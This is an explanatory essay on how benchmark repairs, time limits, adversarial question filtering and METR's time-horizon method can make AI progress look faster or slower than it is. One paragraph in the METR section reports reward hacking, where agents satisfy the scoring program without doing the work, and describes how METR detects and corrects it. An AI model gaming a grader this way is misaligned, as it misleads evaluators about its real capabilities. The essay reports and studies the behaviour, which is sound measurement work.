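In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench under two sets of conditions. The model scored 82 percent on version 2.0 with the standard time limits, and 92.1 percent with the version 2.1 repairs then available and a limit of four hours per task, roughly four times the usual. GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.3 to 75.3 percent under the same changes.

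Anthropic did not test the two changes separately. On the line fitted by Buchanan and colleagues, an agent's score would rise from 82 to about 87 percent, which suggests that the repairs and the extra time each contributed about half of the ten points. This split is rough because individual agents can be well above or below the line and the repairs were not yet final.

Claude Mythos Preview led GPT-5.4 by 13.7 points under the old rules and by 16.8 points under the new ones. A chart that compared GPT-5.4's old score with Mythos's new one would show a lead of 23.8 points. The summary page *Terminal-Bench 2.0* also reports that OpenAI had given a score of 75.1 percent for GPT-5.4 with a specialised harness. Using that score would cut the lead under the old rules to about 7 points.

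Time limits can make a slow agent look incapable. In tests by Buchanan and colleagues, more than half of all failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. The share was 68 percent in Claude Code and 18 percent in Google's Gemini CLI. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. With 32 times as much time, most of that gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

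Because the limit is in minutes rather than steps, the speed of the company's servers also affects the score. Anthropic notes that a model on slower servers completes fewer turns before time runs out. A company could raise its score by installing faster hardware, without changing the model.

Memory and processing power have a smaller effect, but one large enough to change rankings. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in six set-ups, with the same harness and tasks. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limit than in the strictest set-up, where the system shut a task down as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources.

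About two-thirds of the gain came from raising resources above three times the recommended level. Up to that level, the share of attempts that crashed for technical reasons fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent, but the score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above it, crashes fell by only another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4, because agents could now use wasteful methods, such as installing large software packages to solve a problem that needed only a little mathematics.

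Giving agents five times the memory raised SWE-bench scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads smaller than 3 points unless both agents ran under documented, matching conditions. As with harnesses, generous set-ups make progress look faster only if they become more generous over time.

### What a repair does to the yearly rate

Suppose a developer releases a model every six months and each scores 10 points higher than the last, a true rate of 20 points a year. After the second release, the maintainers repair the benchmark, which raises every model's score by 10 points.

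| Month | Score on old tasks | Score on repaired tasks | Score on a chart that switches | Apparent points per year since the last release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 40 | |
| 6 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| 12 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| 18 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 20 |

The chart shows progress doubling in speed and then slowing again, although the models' rate of improvement didn't change. The repair inflates the apparent annual rate of progress by the number of points it adds to the score, divided by the years between the two releases. A 10-point repair therefore adds 10 points a year if the releases are a year apart and 40 if they are three months apart. As developers release models more often, the same repair produces a larger false acceleration.

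Terminal-Bench changed in almost the same way in the summer of 2026. In July the maintainers released version 3.0, with 74 new and harder tasks. In August they released version 4.0, which removed eight of these, revised about 20 and gave every task an eight-hour limit. Snorkel AI lists Claude Fable 5 at 34.1 percent on version 3.0 and 44.5 percent on version 4.0. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, came out 12 weeks after Fable 5 and scored 57.9 percent on version 4.0.

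A chart that joined the scores of 34.1 and 57.9 percent across the two versions would show progress of about 103 points a year. On version 4.0 alone, the rate was about 58 points a year. Both rates are imprecise, because each version 4.0 score has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, and converting a 12-week change to a yearly rate magnifies any error. The models may also have run at different effort settings on the two versions.

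Subtracting a flat 10 points would not correct the chart, because the models gained different amounts. Claude Opus 5's score rose by 11.2 points between the versions, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose by only 2.7.

Replacing the tasks distorts the record far more than repairing them. In the maintainers' announcement of Terminal-Bench 3.0, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8 percent on version 2.1 and 33.8 percent on version 3.0. The replacement also made recent progress look larger. Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Claude Fable 5, trailed it by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0. Scores flatten as they approach 100 percent, but that explains only part of the wider gap, which also doubled in log-odds.

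### The case for repairing tasks

Repairing faulty tasks removes the kind of artificial limit they placed on SWE-bench Verified scores. Three of the tasks later repaired had a pass rate of zero in Terminal-Bench 2.0, but agents solved every task in version 2.1 at least occasionally.

Repairing a benchmark also does little to distort a trend if testers run all the models on the same version. The line fitted to the 19 agents has a slope of 1.04, so two agents 20 points apart on version 2.0 will typically be about 21 points apart on version 2.1. The agents' order also hardly changed. The rank correlation between the versions was 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order), and no agent moved more than three places. Comparisons between agents with similar scores are less reliable. When Buchanan and colleagues gave agents much longer to work, the Chinese model GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on version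 2.1 than on 2.0 and overtook GPT-5.4, which barely improved.

Backfilling costs money, and the Terminal-Bench team has tried to make it cheaper. Under the numbering rule in its version 4.0 announcement, a new first number means testers must run the models again, a new second number means they need only regrade the old results, and a new third number means the old scores still stand. The system stores the files each agent produces, so testers can apply a corrected grader without rerunning the agents.

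The version 4.0 leaderboard now covers models released between late May and late September 2026. The best score rose about 20 points in 15 weeks, from 44.5 percent for Claude Fable 5 in June to 64.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Both models faced the same tasks and limits, so no change of version contributed to the rise. But four months is too short a period to show whether progress was faster than in earlier years.

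Testers cannot always reproduce an old model's score. In April 2026, Anthropic left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of its comparison on the repaired tasks because it could no longer reproduce the model's best earlier results, although Anthropic's tests had matched the reported scores in February.

Repairs may also tend to raise scores, because developers have more reason to report a task that their agent fails unfairly than one that it passes unfairly. Pass rates in version 2.1 show some of this imbalance, rising on 17 of the repaired tasks and falling on 10, but the maintainers clearly looked for both kinds of fault.

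A benchmark can also change when its maintainers leave it alone. About 10 percent of OSWorld's tasks depend on live websites, which can change at any time. In the six months after Terminal-Bench 2.0 was released, outside changes to software packages and websites affected nine of its 89 tasks according to the release note, or 12 according to Buchanan and colleagues.

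## BrowseComp: a benchmark built from questions that models failed

OSWorld and Terminal-Bench changed after their release. Benchmark builders can also affect the apparent rate of progress before release, by keeping only the tasks that current models fail. OpenAI did this for BrowseComp, which it published in April 2025 to test how well agents find information on the web. The best system scored about 51 percent at launch, although the question writers had checked that an earlier version of it failed the questions.

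### Questions written backwards

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but short and easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how the question writers worked backwards from the answer. A writer picked a person, place or thing and then listed properties that together fit nothing else. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant and an actor whose father spent over three decades in law enforcement. Checking one series against these clues is easy, but someone who starts from the clues may have to look through many casts.

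The writers also made sure that the questions were difficult. According to *LakeQA* (2026), a paper on another search benchmark, they tried up to five simple web searches to confirm that none revealed the answer. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, they made the question harder. They also confirmed that ChatGPT (with and without browsing) and an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long, many-step web searches, could not answer the question.

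### Which system counts as the frontier

Most of the systems OpenAI tested at launch scored below 10 percent. Deep Research scored between about 10 and 51.5 percent, depending on how much computing power it used. An analyst could therefore use results from the same month to start the frontier line either below 10 percent or above 50. If progress were steady, the first line would seem to speed up and the second to slow down.

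Tests by other researchers gave an even lower starting point. Allabadi and colleagues tried research agents from Anthropic and Google on 60 BrowseComp questions, and neither answered any correctly. An open-source agent also scored zero at first, then answered six correctly after they improved it. The sample is small, but an agent with a true success rate of 5 percent would have had about a 5 percent chance of missing all 60.

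The same choice arises with *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese counterpart released the same month. It reports scores of 6.2 percent for GPT-4o and 29.1 percent for o1, both without web access, and 42.9 percent for Deep Research. Its model filter was looser than OpenAI's, because writers revised a question only if GPT-4o and DeepSeek, both with web search, consistently found the answer with little effort.

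### Why the same model scores higher on a second run

If a benchmark includes only tasks that a model failed, the model will have failed some of them by chance, so the same model tends to score higher on a second run. The size of this regression to the mean depends partly on how many times the model must fail a task before the builder includes it.

Suppose that a model's true success rates on a large pool of tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that it solves half the pool on average. The builder keeps only the tasks that the model fails k times in a row, and the attempts are independent. A task with success rate p stays in the pool with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaged over all values of p, the share that stays is 1/(k + 1). The share that stays and that the model then solves on one more attempt is the average of p × (1 − p)^k, which is 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). Dividing the second share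 by the first gives:

expected score on a re-run = 1/(k + 2)

| Failures required | Share of tasks kept | Same model's score when run again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 9% | 8% |

If a benchmark starts with 1,000 tasks and keeps only those the model fails on one run, 500 tasks remain, and the model solves about 167 of them on its next run. Requiring more failures weakens this effect but does not remove it.

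The result depends heavily on the even spread. A model that always solved some tasks and never solved the others would still score zero on the tasks it had failed. Real agents seem to be closer to this case. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that agents passed 19.3 percent of single runs and passed all five runs in 13.8 percent of five-run sequences. Tasks with mixed results therefore accounted for only 5.5 of the 19.3 percentage points. If a benchmark builder had kept only the tasks that agents failed on one run, about 81 percent of the total, a second run could have solved at most 7 percent of them.

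The same tests show regression to the mean in both directions. Repeat runs tended to go better on tasks the benchmark had recorded as failures and worse on tasks it had recorded as successes. Across all tasks, the changes almost cancelled out. They would not cancel out in a filtered benchmark, because the builder has removed the tasks recorded as successes.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the effect in a real benchmark. Its filter rejected questions that leading models could answer. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to expert reviewers, and the final exam has 2,500. The filter models scored between 2.7 percent (GPT-4o) and 8.0 percent (o1) on the finished exam.

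Under an even spread, a score of 8 percent would require about ten independent failures per question. A simpler explanation is that most questions were far beyond these models, so few of the failures were bad luck. Guessing may also account for much of the score. About 24 percent of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so guessing on these alone would earn up to about 5 percent. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design and warn that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress.

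### Models that were not in the filter

Filtering lowers a new model's score less than the filter model's, because the two have different weaknesses. In the even-spread example, the filter model scores 33 percent when re-run on the tasks it failed once. A rival that is equally good overall scores 50 percent on those tasks if its successes are unrelated to the filter model's, and 33 percent if exactly the same tasks are hard for it. Real models fall somewhere in between. A frontier line that starts with the filter model and continues with a rival can therefore rise even if the two are equally capable.

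Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with 18 language models and four sets of reading and common-sense questions. They used each model in turn to remove the questions that were easy for it, then tested all 18 on the rest. Filtering generally lowered every model's score. On one set, where most models had scored between 80 and 90 percent, none exceeded 45 percent after filtering with the strongest model. But the filter model's score usually fell the most, dropping it several places in the ranking. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filter model to measure how hard the resulting test is.

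In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had people write reading comprehension questions until a particular model answered wrongly, so that model scored zero on the finished set. They then retrained each of three models ten times on the same data, changing only the random elements of training. The retrained versions gave exactly the right answer to between 11.6 and 18.9 percent of the test questions. These figures show how much a zero can depend on one particular copy of a model, but they do not directly estimate regression to the mean in an agent, because retraining changes a model more than a second run does.

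The choice of filter also changed which model looked better. RoBERTa beat the older model BERT by about four points on the standard test that Bartolo and colleagues used. It led by at least seven points on the questions written to defeat BERT, but on those written to defeat RoBERTa, it scored 16.1 percent, slightly below BERT's 17.3 percent. Measured on the questions written to defeat BERT, progress from BERT to RoBERTa would look larger than on the standard test. Measured on those written to defeat RoBERTa, it would look like a small decline.

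These were small models trained for a single kind of question, and the effect may be larger or smaller for agents. An agent's settings can also affect its score. On BrowseComp-ZH, DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2 percent without web access and 7.6 percent with search on. Zhou and colleagues suspect that unreliable web pages overrode what the model already knew. They had also used DeepSeek with search on to filter the questions, which may have lowered the second score a little.

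### Faulty questions pass the filter

A filter that keeps only the questions a model fails is likely to keep those with wrong answer keys, because the grader marks even a correct response as a failure. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys and a model solves 80 percent of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5 to 21 percent. Later models' scores will then level off at around 79 percent, however capable the models are.

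Phang and colleagues found signs of this in their two question sets that included answers from several people. The stronger the filter model, the less those people had agreed on the answers to the remaining questions. Humanity's Last Exam also contained many errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after experts checked and revised the questions. On questions with a faulty statement or answer, the gain was 30 to 40 points. The errors may not have come from the filter, since people also make mistakes when writing very hard questions.

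Selecting questions that models failed can therefore make the early rise in scores too steep, because some failures were due to chance, and hold scores down later, because some questions are faulty.

### Splitting up the Deep Research score

An early version of Deep Research failed the BrowseComp questions when they were being written, and the launch version answered up to 51.5 percent of them. Some of the early failures may have been due to chance. OpenAI may also have improved the agent between the two versions, or given it more computing power for the launch tests. More computing power alone raised the launch version's score from about 10 to 51.5 percent, so the early version's score would also depend greatly on how much it had. Allabadi and colleagues add that the best result relied on specialised methods.

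Chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since the even-spread assumption is generous and still gives only 33 percent after one failure. The agents from Anthropic and Google were not among the systems named in the filter, yet they scored zero on the sample of 60 questions, so Deep Research was clearly better than they were at this kind of search. But this comparison cannot show how much Deep Research had improved on its own earlier version.

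To find out how much of the 51.5-point gain came from regression to the mean, OpenAI would need to run the early version several times on the final questions and run the launch version with the same computing budget as the early one. If the early version scored 15 percent and the launch version 30 percent, regression to the mean would account for 15 of the 51.5 points, improvement for another 15, and extra computing for the remaining 21.5. If the early version scored close to zero, regression to the mean would have contributed almost nothing.

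An easier check would be to publish the share of draft questions that the early version solved. When a model retries the questions it failed, it cannot do better on average than it would on the whole pool of drafts. If the early version solved 10 percent of the drafts, regression to the mean could contribute at most about 10 points, no matter how its success rates varied across questions.

Another difficulty with re-running an old agent on the live web is that pages change and answers may have appeared online. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, including misleading ones, so testers can give old and new models the same material to search. However, searching a fixed collection is a different test from searching the open web, so these scores cannot extend the original BrowseComp trend line.

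### Two launches in 2026

Selecting questions that models failed does not always produce a low score at launch. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a set of 544 easy prompts chosen this way, on which the five best models still scored between 96 and 98 percent. One task, for example, is to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each prompt needs only a single reply, so the benchmark is not agentic, but it shows how much the strictness of a filter matters.

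Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a family of four related prompts around each seed prompt. They accepted a seed if any of five models made at least one mistake in four tries, so each seed had 20 chances to produce an error. If every model answers a seed correctly 97 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the seed has a 46 percent chance of passing the filter. BrowseComp's writers, by contrast, wanted questions that every system they tested would fail.

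A stricter scoring rule leaves more room for improvement. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all four prompts in a family. Weaker models scored as low as 18.6 percent on this measure, so the exam could probably separate models from earlier years if testers ran them on it. The result would somewhat understate progress, because the builders chose seeds that models available in the spring of 2026 sometimes missed and did not select questions against older models in the same way.

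*EdgeBench* (2026), which the Chinese company ByteDance released in July, has 134 tasks in fields such as software and science. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours and get feedback along the way. ByteDance's researchers looked for tasks with a ceiling so high that no current agent could reach it, though they did not describe selecting individual tasks because models had failed them. They report that agents' learning speed, measured as points gained in two hours, doubles about every three months.

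That figure comes from 18 of the tasks, on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, averaging 6.9 points out of 100. The researchers chose these tasks so that prior knowledge would not affect the comparison, but the choice may also favour stronger models. A model that usually starts well may have started no better than the others on some of these tasks because its first attempt went badly by chance, and some of its later gain would then be regression to the mean. The researchers ran each model three times per task, which reduces this risk.

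Learning speed rose about eightfold in 221 days, from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A doubling time calculated from those two models is two and a half months, slightly faster than the fitted trend. Because the researchers tested every model on the same tasks, repaired tasks and late leaderboard entries cannot have caused the rise. But the data cover too short a period to show whether the doubling time used to be longer.

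The researchers left out models from before September 2025 because, in their view, frontier systems could not yet sustain long runs on their own. Testing older models would probably not show how fast agents improved before then. An agent that starts at 6.9 points can gain at most 93, so for gains to have risen eightfold, GPT-5-Codex must have gained less than about 12. If the same doubling time had held for the previous year, a model from September 2024 would have gained less than one point in two hours. With 18 tasks, testers could hardly distinguish that from zero, so the results would fit both a steady doubling since 2024 and a sudden start in 2025.

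## METR's time horizon: one scale for models of every year

EdgeBench left out older models, which would have scored close to zero on its tasks. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by including tasks so short that even GPT-2, from 2019, could do some of them. This puts models released more than six years apart on one scale, and the resulting chart is among the most widely shared pictures of AI progress.

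### From timed tasks to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. In a three-second task, the model identifies which of four files is a shell script, a file of commands. In a 56-minute task, it writes a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it tries to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

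METR then timed skilled people on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks, METR had no such times and estimated the length instead.

Each model tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log horizon − log task length)))

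This is the curve that Ho and colleagues use to link ability to benchmark scores. Here, ability is the logarithm of the model's horizon and difficulty is the logarithm of the task's length. Ho and colleagues had to infer difficulty from the models' own scores, whereas METR bases it on how long people take. A model has a 50 percent chance of success on a task as long as its horizon. If a model has a one-hour horizon and an 80 percent chance on 12-minute tasks, the curve predicts a 20 percent chance on five-hour tasks.

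Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and drew the best-fitting straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

The chart plots models by release date, so delays in testing do not distort the trend as they can on a leaderboard ordered by date of entry, but they do leave gaps. The update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that METR added a result for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, in February 2026. Results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were still missing in May.

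### Why launch timing matters less

Kwa and colleagues mostly avoided choosing tasks on the basis of current models' failures. HCAST, their main source of longer tasks, was designed to reflect realistic work rather than to be as difficult as possible. Staff wrote 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 before seeing any model attempt them, and dropped only those that more than one person had failed. Later models' gains should therefore owe little to regression to the mean.

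The wide range of task lengths also keeps models away from the flat ends of the S-curve. However, the short tasks mostly take 2 to 15 seconds and the HCAST tasks mostly take more than four minutes, so METR has little data for estimating horizons in between. METR also had to improvise to test old models. GPT-2 could not run in the harness, so METR gave it zero on every longer task. The original GPT-3 was no longer available, so METR tested the closest substitute.

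The harness also varied between models. Most ran in a basic one that carries out a single proposed command at a time. OpenAI's o1 struggled with tools, so METR ran it in a harness that has the model propose six actions, score them and take the best. If this helped o1 more than it would have helped older models, it made the trend line slightly steeper.

### Seven months, and perhaps less since 2024

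The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The growth rate is more certain than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's estimate.

There were signs of a speed-up even in 2025, when o3 was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain. But Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, so they put little confidence in a separate trend for those years.

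Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the short tasks had affected the result. Without those tasks, the horizon grew about 20 percent faster from 2023 to 2025 than it did on the full set from 2019 to 2025, which would mean a doubling time of about 170 days instead of 207. They concluded that the two trends agreed. But the check changed both the tasks and the period, so the difference could reflect faster progress after 2023, a steeper scale among the longer tasks, or both.

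Another check calculated horizons at an 80 percent success rate. These are four to six times shorter but double every 204 days, almost the same rate. This adds less support than it seems to, because the 80 percent figure is not an independent measurement. As METR (2026) explained in a note on the method's limitations, both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable numbers.

When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect the difference comes from SWE-bench Verified's task lengths, which are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code and seem to be too low, especially for the easiest tasks. For example, if a weak model can do 20-minute tasks and a strong one can do 80-minute tasks, their horizons are two doublings apart. If reviewers rate the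 20-minute tasks at five minutes, the difference becomes four doublings and the apparent doubling time halves.

### Time Horizon 1.1 and the falling estimates for GPT-4

In January 2026, METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. It changed 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, for a new total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a different harness, and some had never been near the frontier.

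The estimated horizons of the same models changed between the two versions. The doubling time measured from 2023 onwards fell from 165 days to 131, which makes growth about 26 percent faster. The doubling time measured from 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
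| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The two versions of GPT-4 are near the start of the post-2023 line, so lowering their time horizons makes the line steeper. Because the scale is logarithmic, a change of a few minutes can move a short time horizon a long way. The later GPT-4's time horizon fell by only five minutes, but its point moved as far as Claude Opus 4.5's would have if that model's time horizon had risen by six and a half hours.

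A rough calculation with just the first and last models in the table, which came out 986 days apart, shows how much the early estimate contributes.

| Estimates used | Doublings between the two models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Both old | 5.7 | 172 days |
| New for GPT-4 only | 6.4 | 155 days |
| New for Claude Opus 4.5 only | 5.9 | 167 days |
| Both new | 6.5 | 151 days |

Most of the apparent speed-up between these two models comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4. METR's own trend line uses more models, including GPT-5, whose estimate was revised sharply upward, so the early estimates explain less of the change there. METR attributes the revisions mainly to the new tasks and to chance. It thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers them an improvement overall.

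METR also moved to new testing software, which had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, switching to the new software lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78 minutes, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. On the new tasks, three models were tested with both the old and new software, and each model's horizon was nearly the same with either.

The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days both before and after the revision. But METR had to keep the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The trend since 2019 therefore combines old estimates up to 2022 with lower revised estimates for GPT-4 and higher ones for recent models, which makes it bend upward more than before. If METR could have retested GPT-3.5 and its horizon had fallen as GPT-4's did, some of that bend would have disappeared.

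METR's reported doubling time fell from seven months in 2025 to four months in 2026. Almost half of that drop comes from starting the trend line in 2023 instead of 2019, and the rest comes from revised estimates, so it doesn't show that progress nearly doubled in speed between the two announcements. The old estimates also show a faster trend from 2023, which is evidence that growth did speed up in recent years.

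### What the newest points rest on

METR made another correction in March 2026, in the opposite direction. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, which tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. This had made progress look a little too fast. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, according to METR (2026). In the two-model calculation above, a 20 percent cut to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would lengthen the doubling time from 151 days to about 159.

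A larger problem is that recent models can do most of the tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Taken literally, the two estimates imply a doubling time of two months.

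METR tested how much the 12-hour figure depends on its choices.

| Change to the analysis | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

Oddly, giving the model credit for easy tasks that it had failed lowers its horizon. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to constrain the curve at long task lengths, and a flatter curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. Counting those failures as successes makes the curve steeper, so it reaches 50 percent at a shorter length.

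The result for private tasks shows how much a few tasks can affect the horizon. On four public machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had success rates of 86 to 100 percent, compared with 0 to 50 percent for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. Leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon by 40 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

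Regression to the mean also affects the difficulty ratings, because the task lengths contain errors. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the lengths of the rest. About one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. Some tasks probably rank among the longest only because their estimates were too high, and a model that solves them gets too much credit.

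METR's adjustment made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5, so these errors mainly steepen the recent end of the trend line. If Claude Opus 4.5 stays at five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time between them is four months instead of two. METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain and that the true reduction for frontier models could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

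METR's method also has a bias in the other direction, because it counts only successful human attempts. People often fail at long tasks, and those who succeed may be faster than a typical professional, which would make the tasks look too short. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspected that they might be underestimating the pace of progress.

Another problem is that agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for it with language models, with keywords and by hand, and several people then review the suspicious runs and correct their scores. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR also removed or repaired tasks that were easy to exploit. METR's description of the process does not give the share of runs affected. If newer models cheat more skilfully and reviewers miss it, the time horizons measured for those models will be too high.

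When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This uncertainty makes acceleration especially hard to judge, because steady and accelerating growth differ most in the latest points. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that all four matched it about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

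### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR published its next revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November, two weeks after its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended tasks.

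*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the longest time horizons have reached about a human working week, citing The Information's coverage of models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The doubling time is about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is shorter than the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for the period since 2023 but longer than the 89 days it gave for the period since 2024. The new figure therefore supports continued fast growth but does not show that the doubling time became shorter in 2026. A direct comparison would need the same tasks and starting date.

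The longer tasks fix the worst of the ceiling problem, but their lengths are partly estimates. Errors in those estimates could still inflate the time horizons of the strongest models.

Some of the new tasks call for judgment rather than an answer that a program can check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show that the doubling time does not describe all research work, but they do not measure how fast models are improving at these tasks.

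### Does human time supply the missing units?

Some critics doubt that any of these charts can show acceleration in AI ability. Measuring acceleration requires a scale on which equal distances represent equal differences in ability. Benchmark builders decide how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty, so scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

Progress across the same four models can appear to speed up, hold steady or slow down, depending on the scale. The table uses the earlier example of a one-hour horizon that doubles every six months. It adds the scores the models would get on a test of one-hour tasks if those scores followed METR's curve.

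| Year | Horizon | Hours gained | Doublings gained | Score on one-hour tasks | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | | | 50% | |
| 1 | 4 hours | 3 | 2 | 73% | 23 |
| 2 | 16 hours | 12 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 3 | 64 hours | 48 | 2 | 95% | 7 |

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans partly answers the objection that a benchmark's scale depends on its mix of tasks. An hour means the same thing whatever mix the benchmark's builder chooses. METR claims that the length of task a model can do now doubles every four months instead of every seven. This claim is about hours, so its truth doesn't depend on any theory of what ability is.

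A model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as able. When a task gets somewhat harder, the time people need may multiply rather than rise by a fixed amount. A sum that takes an adult seconds may take a child minutes, and a problem that takes a mathematician an afternoon may take an untrained adult months. If time multiplies in this way, steady growth in ability would appear as exponential growth in hours. Treating hours as ability also leads to the strange conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6, by adding about seven hours to its predecessor's five, gained more ability than AI had in its whole previous history.

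The logarithmic axis avoids that conclusion, but it relies on the assumption that every doubling is an equally large step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for models rises with the time humans need for it, instead of assuming a straight line. They found that difficulty rises steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

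For models near the start of the post-2023 trend, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's confidence intervals. Their method also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, and most of the improvement came from these models.

METR's straight-line method largely ignores the flat stretch, so the stretch does not seem to have created a false acceleration as models passed through it. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's underlying ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the axis, the points almost coincided with METR's. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability on these tasks well, even where the number of minutes is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

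Time horizons also depend on which people are timed on the tasks. In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If contractors always took ten times as long, using their times would make every horizon ten times longer but leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time changes only if the ratio differs between short and long tasks, as seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified.

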